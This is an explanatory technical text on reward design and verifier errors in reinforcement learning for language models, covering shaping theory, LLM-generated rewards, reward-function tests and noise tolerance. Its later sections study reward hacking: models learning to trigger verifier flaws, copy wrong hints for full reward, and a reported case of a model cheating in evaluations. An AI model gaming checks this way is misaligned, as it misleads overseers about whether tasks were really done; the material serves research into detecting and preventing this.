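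The general argument takes one line. Over a path from s₀ to s_T, the discounted extra rewards add up to

Σ γᵗ [ γΦ(sₜ₊₁) − Φ(sₜ) ] = γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀)

The potentials in between cancel, as the intermediate scores do in the sentence-by-sentence toxicity reward. The first term on the right shrinks to zero if the task never ends, and if it does end, the designer sets the potential of the final state to zero. Either way, only −Φ(s₀) remains, which depends only on where the agent started. The total reward of every path from that start therefore shifts by the same amount, as *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) also states, so the best policy stays the same. This still holds with a KL penalty, because a constant added to every reward for a prompt appears in both the numerator and Z(x) in the formula for the ideal policy, and it cancels.

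Ng and colleagues also proved a converse, that any other kind of extra reward can make a worse policy optimal unless the designer knows more about the task. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) corrects a common misreading of the theorem. Single steps around a loop can still earn positive shaping rewards, but no policy can raise its discounted total by looping.

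Because the final potential is set to zero, an agent that stops with nine of ten tests passing loses 0.9 on its last step. This deduction is easy to overlook, but without it the agent keeps the 0.9, and the shaping becomes ordinary partial credit, with the faults that appeared in training on contest problems.

The theorem is of limited use for language models. In GRPO with one total reward per rollout, all rollouts in a group start from the same prompt, so shaping adds the same constant to each total, and subtracting the group mean removes it. Shaping can still speed up an algorithm that uses the reward at every step, such as PPO with a critic. The theorem's guarantee does not cover any dense term that does change the GRPO advantages. The alternative is to let the extra reward distort the goal for a while and then withdraw it. *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* (2025)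 describes an algorithm, PIES, that shrinks the shaping reward to zero by the end of training.

### Eureka's search

Writing dense rewards by hand is slow, and a language model can write them too. The best-known system is Eureka, with which Ma, Liang and colleagues (2023), in *EUREKA*, generated rewards for simulated robots. It works in rounds:

1. GPT-4 receives a description of the task and the parts of the simulator's source code that define what the robot can sense and do. It writes 16 candidate reward functions in Python, each of which returns its separate terms as well as the total.
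2. The training program trains a policy on each candidate that runs, and scores the policy with a fitness function F, such as the rate of success at the task.
3. For the best candidate, the program writes a reflection, a text that lists the value of each term and of F at several points during training.
4. GPT-4 reads the best candidate and its reflection, and writes 16 modified versions.

After five rounds, the system returns the reward function with the highest F. For each task, the team ran this search five times and generated 400 candidates.

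Each round has 16 attempts because many first attempts contain bugs. In every environment the team tried, at least one of the first 16 ran. The modifications can be small. In one example, GPT-4 changed a constant in the term for an object's rotation from 20 to 30 and added a penalty for spinning the object too fast. It also replaced a term equal to the distance between fingertips and object with exp(−10 · distance), which grows as the fingers approach.

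The reflection matters because F only measures whether the robot succeeded. If one term stays flat throughout training, the policy isn't responding to it, and GPT-4 can rescale only that term. When the team showed GPT-4 only the values of F, the average score on nine of the tasks fell by 28.6%. Modifying the best candidate also worked better than drawing more first attempts, as two rounds totaling 32 candidates did better than a single round of 32.

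Eureka's rewards outperformed those written by the researchers who had designed the tasks on 83% of 29 tasks, with an average normalised improvement of 52%. The training algorithm's settings had been tuned for the human rewards, which favoured them, but Eureka also had an advantage because it selected its rewards using the same F that measured the final result. When the search started from a human-written reward, it produced rewards that beat both the human reward and ordinary Eureka on every task the team selected for that experiment. Ma, Liang and colleagues suggest that people generally know which quantities matter but are less good at building a reward from them.

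Later systems mostly change how the search stores and varies its candidate rewards. Chang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *R2E*, point out that Eureka builds each round on the best reward from the previous round, even if an earlier one was better. R2E keeps a pool of the five best rewards so far and uses the language model in three roles, to propose unusual rewards, stabilise the best one, and combine good ones. When every method used the same language model, the average score on six tasks was 1.46 for Eureka and 2.49 for R2E, where 1 is the score of the human-written reward. More than half of R2E's total comes from one task, opening a cabinet, on which the human reward did very badly. Without that task, the averages are 1.13 for Eureka and 1.36 for R2E. On another task, turning an object in a robot hand, Eureka did worse than the human reward.

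### Who measures success

Someone has to supply the fitness measure F before such a search can start. Hazra, Sygkounas and colleagues (2024), in *REvolve*, call this a chicken-and-egg dilemma because anyone able to write a good fitness measure could arguably write a good reward just as easily.

The robot results address part of this objection. For Eureka's tasks, F is itself a possible reward, and training on it directly is the baseline, set to 0 on the normalised scale. In the tests by Chang, Liu and colleagues, human-written rewards score 1 on that scale and generated ones score higher. A measure can therefore be too sparse to learn from and still be good enough to choose between rewards. It is also much easier to write a measure such as "the cabinet is open" than a formula that guides a hand towards the handle.

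The objection holds for tasks such as driving well, where nobody can write down what counts as success. Hazra and colleagues had people watch pairs of driving videos and choose the better one, then computed F from their choices. The outer loop therefore depends on human preferences, although the reward that trains the policy is still an ordinary program. Other methods use a model instead of people. *Leveraging LLMs for reward function design in reinforcement learning control tasks* (2025) has a language model derive the measure from the task description, and *Reward Evolution with Graph-of-Thoughts* (2025) has a vision-language model judge the robot's attempts. This removes the human work, but an error in how the model defines or judges success then misdirects the entire search.

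### Searching for a language model's reward

Ahmadi and colleagues applied the same kind of search to mathematical reasoning. The language model Kimi K2 wrote ten reward functions in each of five rounds. The researchers used each function, together with the same three hand-written ones, to train Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct for 500 steps of GRPO. They judged each function by the trained model's score on GSM8K, which depends on an answer key that people wrote. Kimi K2 saw the ranked results before writing the next ten functions. The search took about 40 hours on one graphics card.

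| Rewards used in training | Accuracy on GSM8K |
|---|---|
| Three hand-written functions | 43.8% |
| The same plus the best generated one | 64.9% |
| The same plus one from each round | 66.0% |
| The same plus five drawn at random | 2.4% |

The best generated function counts the lines of reasoning and gives 3 points for three or more, regardless of the answer. A model could easily earn those points by padding, so the team checked the trained model's outputs. Correct outputs averaged 6.5 lines and incorrect ones 5.5. The correct outputs also contained more arithmetic, which is evidence against empty padding.

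Three of the 50 generated functions ruined the model, and all three imposed heavy penalties whether or not the answer was correct. Judging by their names, two of them, "efficiency versus accuracy" and "thinking length range", seem to repeat versions of the mistake in the worked example above. One of the three was among the five drawn at random. The collapse of that run shows only that one bad term can ruin a summed reward, though Ahmadi and colleagues take it as evidence that their feedback loop produced the gain. The candidates' average F1 rose only slightly over the five rounds, from 0.596 to 0.632, with a dip in the third.

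The 66% should also be read with caution. The team ranked the candidates on the same 1,319 test questions that it used for the final scores. This selection can't explain a gain of 22 points, but formatting may explain part of it. When the team accepted answers outside the required tags, a set with three generated functions rose from 58.5% to 67.7%, level with the best set's 67.3%, so the apparent advantage of that larger set came entirely from its use of the tags.

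### RLAR: a different reward for each query

*RLAR* (Feng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses agents to choose a reward for each query instead of searching for one function. The system keeps a library of scoring tools, which at first contains one general reward model. For each query, a language model decides whether any tool in the library fits. If none does, the system can search the model-sharing site Hugging Face for a suitable reward model of at most about 10 billion parameters and wrap it as a callable tool. Alternatively, it can plan up to five ways of checking the answer and write the best one as a Python program, such as a numeric comparison for mathematics or a test runner for code. The system checks new tools before adding them to the library for use on later queries.

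The team trained two models on a mixture of mathematics, code, translation and conversation. The table gives averages over all benchmarks. Its last figure is calculated from the reported gain of 61.9%.

| Reward | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 37.8 | 29.1 |
| Best single reward model | 34.1 | 39.1 |
| Measures that people chose for each task | 33.6 | 44.4 |
| GPT-5 as judge | 39.9 | 45.9 |
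| RLAR | 41.7 | 47.1 |

RLAR also used about 80% fewer paid tokens than the GPT-5 judge, since a program written by an agent costs almost nothing to rerun. In a separate test of identifying the better answer, choosing a reward model for each query gave 90.4% accuracy, compared with 87.2% for the best single model.

The human-designed baseline rewarded exact numerical matches, which is also how GSM8K is scored. Training with this reward raised Qwen's GSM8K score from 32.0% to 95.3% but lowered Llama's from 60.5% to 42.4%. Something other than the choice of reward probably went wrong in the Llama run, so RLAR's lead over human design is uncertain on Llama. On Qwen, the lead is under three points.

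RLAR is only partly free of preference labels, because the reward models it finds for conversation were usually trained on them. Unlike Eureka, it also doesn't test its rewards against an outside measure. For each new tool, it checks that a reward model's description agrees with its documentation or that a generated program runs, so a verifier that runs without errors but accepts wrong answers could pass.

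### Testing a reward before training on it

Ahmadi and colleagues required candidate reward functions to pass a similar check, which rejected forbidden imports, ran the code in a locked-down environment and confirmed that it returned a list of numbers of the right length. The three functions that ruined training all passed. A useful test has to check the scores themselves, using outputs whose correct scores the developer already knows.

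| Test case | Expected result | Fault that a different result exposes |
|---|---|---|
| A known solution | Full reward | A check that is too strict, or a broken tool |
| A correct solution by another route | Full reward | A check tied to the details of the reference |
| An empty output, or an agent that does nothing | No reward | Credit for conditions that hold from the start |
| The known solution with a step missing or a value wrong | Less than full reward | A condition that the function never tests |
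| Every possible answer at once | No reward | A search that only looks for the right string |
| The same output scored twice | The same score | A function that changes the data it reads |

If the reward is a weighted sum, the developer should also write a few outputs, rank them from best to worst, and check that their rewards follow the same order. The worked example would have failed this test, because the guess scores 0.19 and the long correct answer only 0.15.

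*Envs-FORGE* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model to rewrite existing terminal tasks, including their data files, solution, tests and machine set-up. A task enters the training set only if its solution earns a reward of 1 under its own tests, the condition in the first row of the table. Each of the four generation methods that the team compared created between 194 and 210 task folders to produce 100 accepted tasks. The system also aims for tasks that the policy solves about half the time, where GRPO groups have mixed results. If the policy passes a task 90% of the time, for example, the system assumes that adding constraints will lower the pass rate to about 65%, and it favours that version over an equally easy variation.

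Training on 100 such tasks raised Qwen 3.5 35B from 40.0% to 49.2% on one set of terminal tasks and from 23.0% to 29.4% on another. The best of the simpler methods for generating tasks came within 2.4 points of these scores on both sets. All four methods used the same entry check, so these results don't measure how much the check contributes.

A reward function should be tested on a failed attempt as well as a known solution, because a function that accepts everything would also give the known solution full marks. *Anchor* (2026), which presents 300 tasks in the business software Odoo, reports that on every task the stored solution earned full reward and doing nothing earned zero. Some tasks ask for the cheapest purchase, and the agent can edit the price field of an order, so the reward function computes the spending from the vendors' own offers. The developers also searched all perfect-scoring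 runs for any that had spent less than the best possible plan, which would have been a sure sign of a fault, and found none.

Zhu and colleagues ran τ-bench with another worthless agent, which printed all the data. It passed 40% of the airline tasks and 9.6% of the shop tasks, somewhat more than their idle agent did.

*CrossEnv* (Yu, Lan and colleagues, 2026) has the most extensive tests, because its tasks combine several generated applications, such as flight booking and restaurant reservation, and a fault in any of them can make the reward wrong. Each tool must return correct outputs, make the intended changes and handle errors, and a coding agent repairs any that fail. The system then tests the verification rules on deliberately flawed runs, with an operation left out or a value wrong. After that, it resets the applications, replays the reference solution and requires every rule to pass.

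The replay can miss faulty rules, because they come partly from the same solution and will tend to fit it. So five agents also attempt each task from the instruction alone, and the task is kept only if at least two succeed. This filter catches instructions that leave out something essential and rules that reject other valid solutions. It also discards many sound tasks because they are hard. If agents solve a task 20% of the time, it has a 26% chance of passing, compared with 81% for a task they solve half the time.

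After imitation learning and then reinforcement learning on 2,954 examples in total, Qwen3-8B's score rose from 7.0 to 14.0 on VitaBench, a benchmark of coordinated service tasks, and from 1.7 to 10.8 on a shopping benchmark. As with Envs-FORGE, the gains come from the whole training recipe, not just the tests.

Developers can also check how well their tests detect faults by deliberately planting some in a reward function. *When Agent Evaluation Becomes Unreliable* (2026) did this with the reward functions of a shop benchmark, an airline benchmark and a small invented application, creating 21 faulty versions of each that covered seven kinds of fault. Of the 63 faulty versions, 57 demonstrably behaved differently from the original, and a suite of eight checks caught 54 of them. One kind of fault had already occurred in practice, when an earlier version of the benchmark's own reward function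 altered the application's data while scoring and never restored them.

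## How much random error in the reward training tolerates

Tests like these reduce a verifier's errors but rarely eliminate them. Two rates describe the remaining errors. The false-positive rate a is the share of wrong outputs that the verifier accepts, and the false-negative rate b is the share of correct outputs it rejects.

### The average reward under random errors

Suppose an output is correct with probability p. The verifier accepts a correct output with probability 1 − b and a wrong one with probability a, so the expected reward is

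p(1 − b) + (1 − p)a = a + (1 − a − b)p

With a = 0.1 and b = 0.2, a correct output earns 0.8 on average and a wrong one 0.1. The gap is 0.7, compared with 1 for a perfect verifier. Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers*, derive the same relation by assuming that the chance of an error depends only on whether the output is correct. Under that assumption, correct outputs earn more on average whenever a + b is below 1. The constant a raises every output's average reward equally, so it drops out of the average gradient. The gradient keeps its direction and shrinks to 0.7 of its length.

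This holds even if most of the accepted outputs are wrong. When a policy succeeds 10% of the time, this verifier accepts about 8 correct outputs and 9 wrong ones out of every 100. Training still favours correct outputs because each is eight times as likely to earn the reward as a wrong one (80% versus 10%).

*Rate or Fate?* (2026) uses J for the factor 1 − a − b and finds that the effect of errors changes sharply at J = 0. When J is positive, errors mainly slow training down. When J is zero, training favors neither correct nor wrong outputs, and when J is negative, wrong outputs come to dominate. A random reward has a J of 0 because it accepts correct and wrong outputs equally often. Qwen2.5-Math-7B still improved when trained on random rewards, but Shao and colleagues traced that gain to clipping, which the formula leaves out.

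With a KL penalty, errors also change the policy that training converges to. In the first section's example, a 0/1 reward and a β of 0.5 raised the success rate from 20% to 65%. If errors reduce the gap to 0.7, the ideal policy reaches only 50%, and a developer would have to lower β to 0.35 to restore 65%.

### What the errors cost in samples

Random errors shrink the gap and also add noise of their own. If correct and wrong outputs have gradients of similar size, an equally reliable update needs more outputs by a factor of roughly

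q(1 − q) / [ (1 − a − b)² · p(1 − p) ]

where q = a + (1 − a − b)p is the share of outputs that the verifier accepts. The table gives this factor for three verifiers that all have a J of 0.7.

| Success rate of the policy | a = 0.1, b = 0.2 | Only false positives, a = 0.3 | Only false negatives, b = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 19.7 | 43.9 | 1.4 |
| 20% | 2.3 | 3.1 | 1.5 |
| 50% | 2.0 | 1.9 | 1.9 |
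| 90% | 4.5 | 1.5 | 5.3 |

On hard problems, false positives do far more harm than false negatives, because the wrong outputs that the verifier accepts outnumber the few correct ones. False negatives do more harm once the policy solves nearly every problem.

The average holds only over many groups. For the four ticket answers, one of which is correct, a verifier with a = 0.1 and b = 0.2 scores all four correctly 58% of the time. It accepts the correct answer along with at least one wrong one 22% of the time, and rejects everything 15% of the time. In the remaining 5%, it rejects the correct answer and accepts at least one wrong one, so the update goes the wrong way. A short run may contain several such groups by chance.

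### Reversed test results in coding

In *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026) deliberately corrupted rewards to measure how much this harmed training. They trained Qwen3 8B with GRPO on 374 short Python problems, each with three unit tests, and scored it on 90 other problems using the true tests. The reward was the share of tests passed. In the main experiment, they decided at random, for each group of 16 rollouts, whether to reverse all of its test results. The table averages two late evaluations over three to six runs per row.

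| Groups reversed | Test score | Change from clean rewards, in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 89.0 | |
| 10% | 88.4 | −0.6 (−3.0 to +1.8) |
| 20% | 88.4 | −0.6 (−2.9 to +1.8) |
| 30% | 87.0 | −2.0 (−4.2 to +0.2) |
| 40% | 80.6 | −8.4 (−13.1 to −3.8) |
| 50% | 35.5 | −53.5 (too uncertain to bound usefully) |

The model scored 48.7 before training, so even with 30% of groups reversed it kept about 95% of the gain. Training broke down somewhere between 30% and 50%. At 50%, the final scores of the four runs had a standard deviation of 34 points. The model could still learn from a penalty for leaving out the code block, because the corruption did not affect that penalty.

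Reversing a whole group is a mild kind of error. It flips the sign of every advantage in the group, so reversing a share e of the groups multiplies the average advantage by 1 − 2e, but the outputs in each group are still ranked either perfectly or exactly backwards. A real verifier is more likely to misjudge individual outputs, which scrambles the ranking. When the team reversed each rollout's results independently with a probability of 10%, Qwen3 8B finished at 86.3 and GLM4 9B at 83.5, compared with 88.4 for both with clean rewards. These figures come from only one or two runs, but they suggest that the tolerance of 20% would not carry over to independent errors.

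Plesner and colleagues also replaced the test runner with a language model that predicted whether each test would pass. With a 30-billion-parameter judge, Qwen3 8B reached a best score of 87.1, compared with 90.0 for real tests. With a 4-billion-parameter judge, Qwen3 8B peaked at 70.4 early in training and then fell to 65.2, while the scores the judge gave kept rising. Both judges accepted over 90% of correct code. The smaller judge accepted more incorrect code, but the two are not directly comparable because each evaluated code from the model trained with it.

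Random reward errors had almost no effect in a check on graduate-level science questions. Qwen3 8B scored 54.0% before training, 60.0% after training with clean rewards, 60.4% with 5% of groups reversed and 60.3% with 30% reversed. Each score after training comes from the best checkpoint of a single run, and these scores differ by less than one question out of 198.

### Rubric verdicts from cheap judges

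In *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough*, Plesner, Northcutt and colleagues (2026) varied the quality of the judge instead of adding noise. They trained Qwen3 models with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters on each judge's rubric verdicts. The models trained on medical tasks from HealthBench, and the largest also trained on legal and financial tasks. Three frontier models (Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5) graded the trained policies as reference judges, and the team measured each training judge by how often it agreed with these reference judges.

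The table shows seven of the twelve judges on the hard part of HealthBench. J is calculated from the published accuracy, precision and recall, so it is approximate.

| Training judge | Agreement with references | J | 8B score | 1.7B score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 85% | 0.7 | 34 | 26 |
| GPT oss 20B | 81% | 0.6 | 28 | 21 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 79% | 0.6 | 34 | 27 |
| Grok 4.20 | 78% | 0.5 | 32 | not available |
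| Qwen3 8B | 77% | 0.6 | 8 | 6 |
| Qwen3 Next 80B | 65% | 0.3 | 29 | 19 |
| LFM2 24B | 52% | 0.1 | 21 | 3 |
| No training | | | 16 | 8 |

A judge that disagreed with the references on about a third of the criteria still nearly doubled the larger model's score. With LFM2 24B as the judge, whose verdicts were close to random, the larger model improved slightly, but the smallest collapsed and its answers shrank from 808 tokens to about one. J alone did not predict that the Qwen3 8B judge would fail. Its error rates were similar to Gemma 4 26B's, but every model trained on its verdicts ended below its starting score. Plesner and colleagues could not find the cause.

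Gemma 4 26B costs about $0.45 per 1,000 tasks, compared with $133 for Claude Opus 4.6. Averaged over three subjects, it came within one point of the best judge and captured 95% of the available improvement. However, the team picked it after seeing the results. They also never trained a policy on a frontier reference judge, so a better judge might have produced a better model. A second, even cheaper choice lost 2.7 points on average and 6.2 on the mixed set of easier and harder medical tasks.

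The title's claim is also too optimistic for small models. On that mixed set, the 1.7-billion-parameter model started at 29 points and scored lower after training with seven of the eleven judges tested. There were no controlled repeats with different random seeds, so small differences between judges mean little.

### Results that disagree

Plesner and colleagues cite a 2026 rebuttal, *Noisy Data Is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, in which Zhu and Kang argue that noise does hurt performance. Cai and colleagues found a case of this in mathematics. They simulated a verifier that accepts 20% of wrong answers. It rejects 5% of correct answers in a standard format and 45% of those in an awkward format, such as a decimal. J is 0.75 for the standard format and 0.35 for the awkward one, so the formula predicts slower learning. Instead, the average score of Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B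 fell from 20.3 before training to 17.6 after it. The formula's assumption did not hold because the errors depended on the format as well as on correctness.

### Correcting for known error rates

If a developer knows a and b, the formula can be run backwards. For an observed reward r, Cai and colleagues define

corrected reward = (r − a) / (1 − a − b)

With a = 0.1 and b = 0.2, an accepted output gets a reward of 1.29 and a rejected one gets −0.14. A correct output then gets 0.8 × 1.29 − 0.2 × 0.14 = 1 on average, and a wrong one gets 0. The correction restores the average reward, but it doesn't recover the lost information, and it amplifies the random errors along with the signal. If the estimated error rates are too high, the divisor is too small and the rewards vary more.

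GRPO's normalisation cancels this correction because it only shifts and rescales the rewards. The team therefore stopped dividing by the group's standard deviation in the corrected runs. The corrected reward gave an average of 31.2 in the format experiment, but the comparison with 17.6 also reflects the change in normalisation, so it doesn't isolate the benefit of knowing the error rates.

The other method needs only b. It replaces the advantage with b for an accepted output and b − 1 for a rejected one, here +0.2 and −0.8. These weights average 0.8 × 0.2 − 0.2 × 0.8 = 0 for correct outputs and 0.1 × 0.2 − 0.9 × 0.8 = −0.7 for wrong ones. Training therefore makes wrong outputs less likely, which leaves more probability for correct ones. This method reached 31.9 in the format experiment and was less sensitive to a wrong estimate of b.

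To estimate b during training, a small language model rechecks a random sample of the answers that a rule-based verifier rejected. Suppose the rules accept 500 answers and reject 500, and the model overturns 20 of the 100 rejections it rechecks. That implies about 100 wrongly rejected answers in total, so b is about 100/600, or 17%. The estimate assumes that the rules never accept a wrong answer and that the small model is right whenever it overturns a rejection.

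### False positives and false negatives in practice

Cai and colleagues also tested the method with the errors of real verifiers. The scores are averages over six mathematics benchmarks.

| Reward | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | Llama-3.2-3B | Qwen2.5-Math-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 20.3 | 45.2 | 12.6 | 25.2 |
| Rules | 31.6 | 50.8 | 15.9 | 41.1 |
| Small language model as judge | 27.0 | 49.6 | 8.7 | 29.6 |
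| Rules, with rejections rechecked | 30.1 | 51.2 | 14.1 | 39.3 |
| Rechecks used to estimate b, with corrected weights | 33.7 | 53.2 | 17.3 | 43.1 |

Rules mostly err by rejecting correct answers, while language-model judges often err by accepting wrong ones. Training with the rules gave better results than training with the judge on all four models, and the judge left Llama worse than before training. Letting TinyV, a small model, overturn the rules' rejections lowered the score on three of the four, presumably because it accepted wrong answers. TinyV's developers had reported gains from the same kind of recheck, so the benefit seems to depend on the set-up.

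These results fit the failure of the 4-billion-parameter coding judge, and groups in which all 16 outputs are wrong plausibly explain them. False negatives cannot occur in such a group, and it has no effect on training unless the verifier accepts a wrong output. With a false-positive rate of 10%, the verifier accepts at least one of the 16 in 81% of these groups, and GRPO then reinforces a wrong answer.

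These results don't measure the two kinds of error separately, because the verifiers also differ in other ways. Plesner and colleagues varied a and b independently in 25 training runs, but their design could not separate the effects of the two. For each group of outputs, one random draw determined whether all passes became failures, and another determined whether all failures became passes. Either flip alone gave every output in the group the same reward, so every advantage was zero. Swapping a and b therefore did not change the learning signal from correctness.

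### Errors that the model can repeat

In the coding experiment, the program drew new errors each time a problem came up, so the errors had no pattern for the model to learn. Real verifiers make the same mistake on the same kind of output, and their false-positive rate can rise during training.

Suppose 5% of a model's outputs are correct and 1% are wrong but contain a phrase that the verifier always accepts. The verifier rejects the other 94%, so its false-positive rate is about 1% and J is 0.99. With a β of 0.25, the ideal policy multiplies the weight of every accepted output by e⁴, or about 55. Correct outputs rise to 65% of the total and outputs with the phrase rise to 13%, so the verifier now accepts 37% of the wrong outputs. If the verifier had instead accepted wrong outputs at random at the same 1% rate, correct outputs would have reached 73% and the false-positive rate would have stayed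 at 1%.

On a harder problem, where only 0.1% of outputs are correct at the start, correct outputs would reach 3% and outputs with the phrase would reach 34%. An error rate measured before training therefore applies only to the outputs the model was writing at the time.

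## When a model learns to satisfy the check and not the task

When a verifier's error is repeatable rather than random, such as always accepting a certain phrase, the outputs that trigger it earn the reward every time, so training makes them more common. This can happen even if the policy has no information about the error, as long as it writes the phrase by chance often enough for the first few rewards to take effect.

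The broken sentences that earned high ROUGE scores in 2017 are an early example. A model can exploit a test suite in the same way if the suite accepts incomplete patches.

### Delays, plateaus and collapses

In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (2026), Egashira, Vero and colleagues added errors of their choice to an exact verifier. They trained OLMo3-7B and Qwen3-1.7B-Base on sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756, using DAPO, a variant of GRPO, for up to 500 steps. Without the added errors, both models improved from about 20% correct to about 90%. Because the team knew every correct answer, they could track true accuracy alongside the reward.

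| Error added to the verifier | Effect on the true score |
|---|---|
| Random errors at a rate of 20% or 50% | Rose more slowly, mostly to a similar level |
| Rejects correct answers in one common format | Rose more slowly |
| Rejects correct answers written in English | Rose after a longer delay |
| Accepts answers close to the right one | Levelled off too low |
| Accepts any output that contains "Certainly" | Levelled off too low |
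| Accepts any output that contains "python" | Fell almost to zero |

Rejecting correct answers did limited harm because a model can change the form of its answer and still be right. When the verifier rejected answers in English, Qwen learned to answer in Chinese, and OLMo learned to insert repetitive words that misled the language detector.

Training could not recover from wrong acceptances in the same way. With the verifier that tolerated near misses, the false-positive rate approached 100% by about step 50. Almost every output in a group then received the reward, so the advantages were zero and learning stopped while the answers were still only roughly right.

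The two keywords had such different effects because they appeared in different kinds of responses. "Certainly" opened ordinary worked solutions, most of them sound, while "python" came with imitation program code followed by an arbitrary number. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a review of 58 studies of verifier errors, reports a pass@1 of 85.6% with the exact verifier, 64.3% with the "Certainly" error and 0.6% with the "python" error.

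Egashira and colleagues measure this difference with what they call the conditional advantage of a pattern t:

C(t) = average true advantage of the outputs that contain t

The true advantage is the one an exact verifier would give. In the example of the four ticket answers, the correct answer had an advantage of +1.73 and each wrong answer had −0.58. A phrase's conditional advantage is +0.58 if it occurs in the correct answer and one wrong answer, and −0.58 if it occurs only in two wrong answers.

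Patterns that were common at the start led to collapse if their conditional advantage was negative and to a plateau if it was positive. Rare patterns with a negative conditional advantage mostly faded before they did damage, because the correct answers that earned the reward did not contain them. Rare patterns with a positive conditional advantage could still spread, because they appeared with correct answers.

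A verifier with a lower error rate before training can produce a worse model. In one comparison, a verifier that accepted near misses on only one side of the right answer accepted fewer wrong answers at the start than one that accepted them on both sides. But the models trained with it did worse, especially OLMo, presumably because the one-sided reward pushed them to consistently overestimate or underestimate.

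### Two digits out of twelve

Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, work out when hacks gain on correct answers. A hack here is a wrong output that the verifier accepts. The theory assumes that the verifier never rejects a correct output and that training follows the exact gradient. If p is the share of outputs that the verifier accepts, and q is the share of those that are hacks, then

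share of correct outputs = p(1 − q)

If p rises from 0.70 to 0.80 while q rises from 0.40 to 0.55, the average reward goes up but correct outputs fall from 42% to 36%. In general, correctness falls whenever

p · (rate of change of q) > (1 − q) · (rate of change of p)

To find what drives q, the theory gives each group of outputs a vector s, the gradient of the logarithm of the group's total probability. With G for correct outputs, H for hacks and N for rejected outputs, the hacked share grows exactly when

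(s_H − s_G) · (s_G − s_N) + q‖s_H − s_G‖² > 0

The first term is positive if a change that favours correct outputs over rejected ones also favours hacks over correct ones. It can also be negative, which holds hacking back. The second term is never negative, and it grows with q if the vectors stay the same. Hacking can therefore reinforce itself, because a larger share of hacks among the accepted outputs gives hacks more weight in the next update.

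The smallest example has one hack, one correct output and one rejected output, each with its own parameter. The logarithm of the ratio of the hack's probability to the correct output's probability then changes at the rate (1 − p)(p_H − p_G), where p_H is the probability of the hack, p_G is that of the correct output, and p is their sum. If the hack starts at 40%, the correct output at 30% and the rejected output at 30%, the rate is 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.03. The hack therefore becomes more likely relative to the correct output, even though both earn the same reward. Real networks share parameters between outputs, so they need not follow this rule.

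The training record of prompts, outputs, rewards and gradients does not show how much hacking is going on, because it would be the same whether all the accepted outputs were correct or some were wrong. Moya and colleagues prove that no monitor can reliably detect hacks from this record alone, and that no correction based on it can guarantee fewer hacks without a loss of correct outputs. The proof does not apply to a monitor with independent knowledge of what the task requires.

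A test of the theory used a task with an obvious shortcut. Each prompt gives a table that turns the digits 1 and 2 into pairs of digits, such as 1 → 21 and 2 → 12, and six digits to translate. With this table, 122112 becomes 211212212112. The verifier checks only the last pair of the twelve digits. The prompt also contains a hint that ends in the right pair but starts incorrectly, so a model that copies the hint gives a wrong answer and still earns the full reward.

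The team first trained Qwen2-0.5B, a model with half a billion parameters, to imitate demonstrations. Of these, 30% were correct, 30% copied the hint and 40% ended in the wrong pair. They then ran 20 rounds of GRPO without a KL penalty, using two prompts per round and eight outputs per prompt. They repeated this training with five random seeds.

Other runs included audits, which reveal whether an accepted output is correct. The program uses the audited outputs to estimate the direction in which hacks become more likely, then subtracts it from the update. A refined version, projected audit correction, removes the part of the correction that would change the acceptance rate. If the correction doesn't change that rate, any probability it takes from hacks has to go to correct outputs. When the program audits only a quarter of the accepted outputs, it counts each hack it finds four times so that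 the estimate is right on average.

| Training | Accepted | Correct | Hacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 69.5% | 30.5% | 39.1% |
| GRPO | 99.4% | 2.2% | 97.2% |
| GRPO, projected correction, all accepted outputs audited | 98.9% | 97.2% | 1.7% |
| GRPO, projected correction, half audited | 99.1% | 93.9% | 5.2% |
| GRPO, projected correction, a quarter audited | 99.5% | 95.2% | 4.4% |
| GRPO, plain correction, a quarter audited | 99.5% | 96.1% | 3.4% |

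Plain GRPO raised acceptance and lowered correctness with every seed. A developer who watched only the reward would have seen a nearly perfect run. When training started from a second mixture of demonstrations, correctness fell from 31.2% to 0.5%.

Auditing a quarter of the accepted outputs kept nearly all the benefit of full auditing and took an average of 72 labels per run instead of 293. Projection mainly saved time. After five rounds with full auditing, the projected version was 85.0% correct on a separate set of prompts, compared with 65.6% for the plain version, which finished level or slightly ahead.

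The size of the effect depends heavily on the experiment's design. The demonstrations had already taught the model to copy the hint, and a program supplied perfect audit labels. Human auditors make mistakes, and a hack that occurs once in ten thousand outputs could be absent from a small sample.

### Larger models, in training and in evaluation

Most training experiments on verifier errors use small models. Of the 46 studies in Gupta and Joshi's review that train a policy, 44 use a Qwen model, and few go beyond 32 billion parameters. These studies still show that hacking can come from several stages of training. In one, six models first imitated solutions, 1.2% of which contained hacking. Two of the six began to hack within 100 steps of reinforcement learning, and their true scores collapsed. Without the imitation stage, two of eight models learned to hack, and their true scores levelled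 off.

Hacking may also affect a model's behaviour outside the task where it learned to hack. Moya and colleagues cite *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic, 2025) as evidence that learned hacking can generalise to broader misalignment. A faulty check in training is therefore more serious than its effect on one benchmark score would suggest.

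In a June evaluation, METR (2026), an organisation that tests AI models independently, detected more cheating by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had tested with the same agent software. METR counts it as cheating when a model exploits a fault in the test environment or uses a strategy that the task forbids. The evaluation tried to measure the model's time horizon, which is the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need.

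| Treatment of detected cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Counted as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out of the data | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counted as success | Over 270 hours | Beyond the range the tasks can measure |

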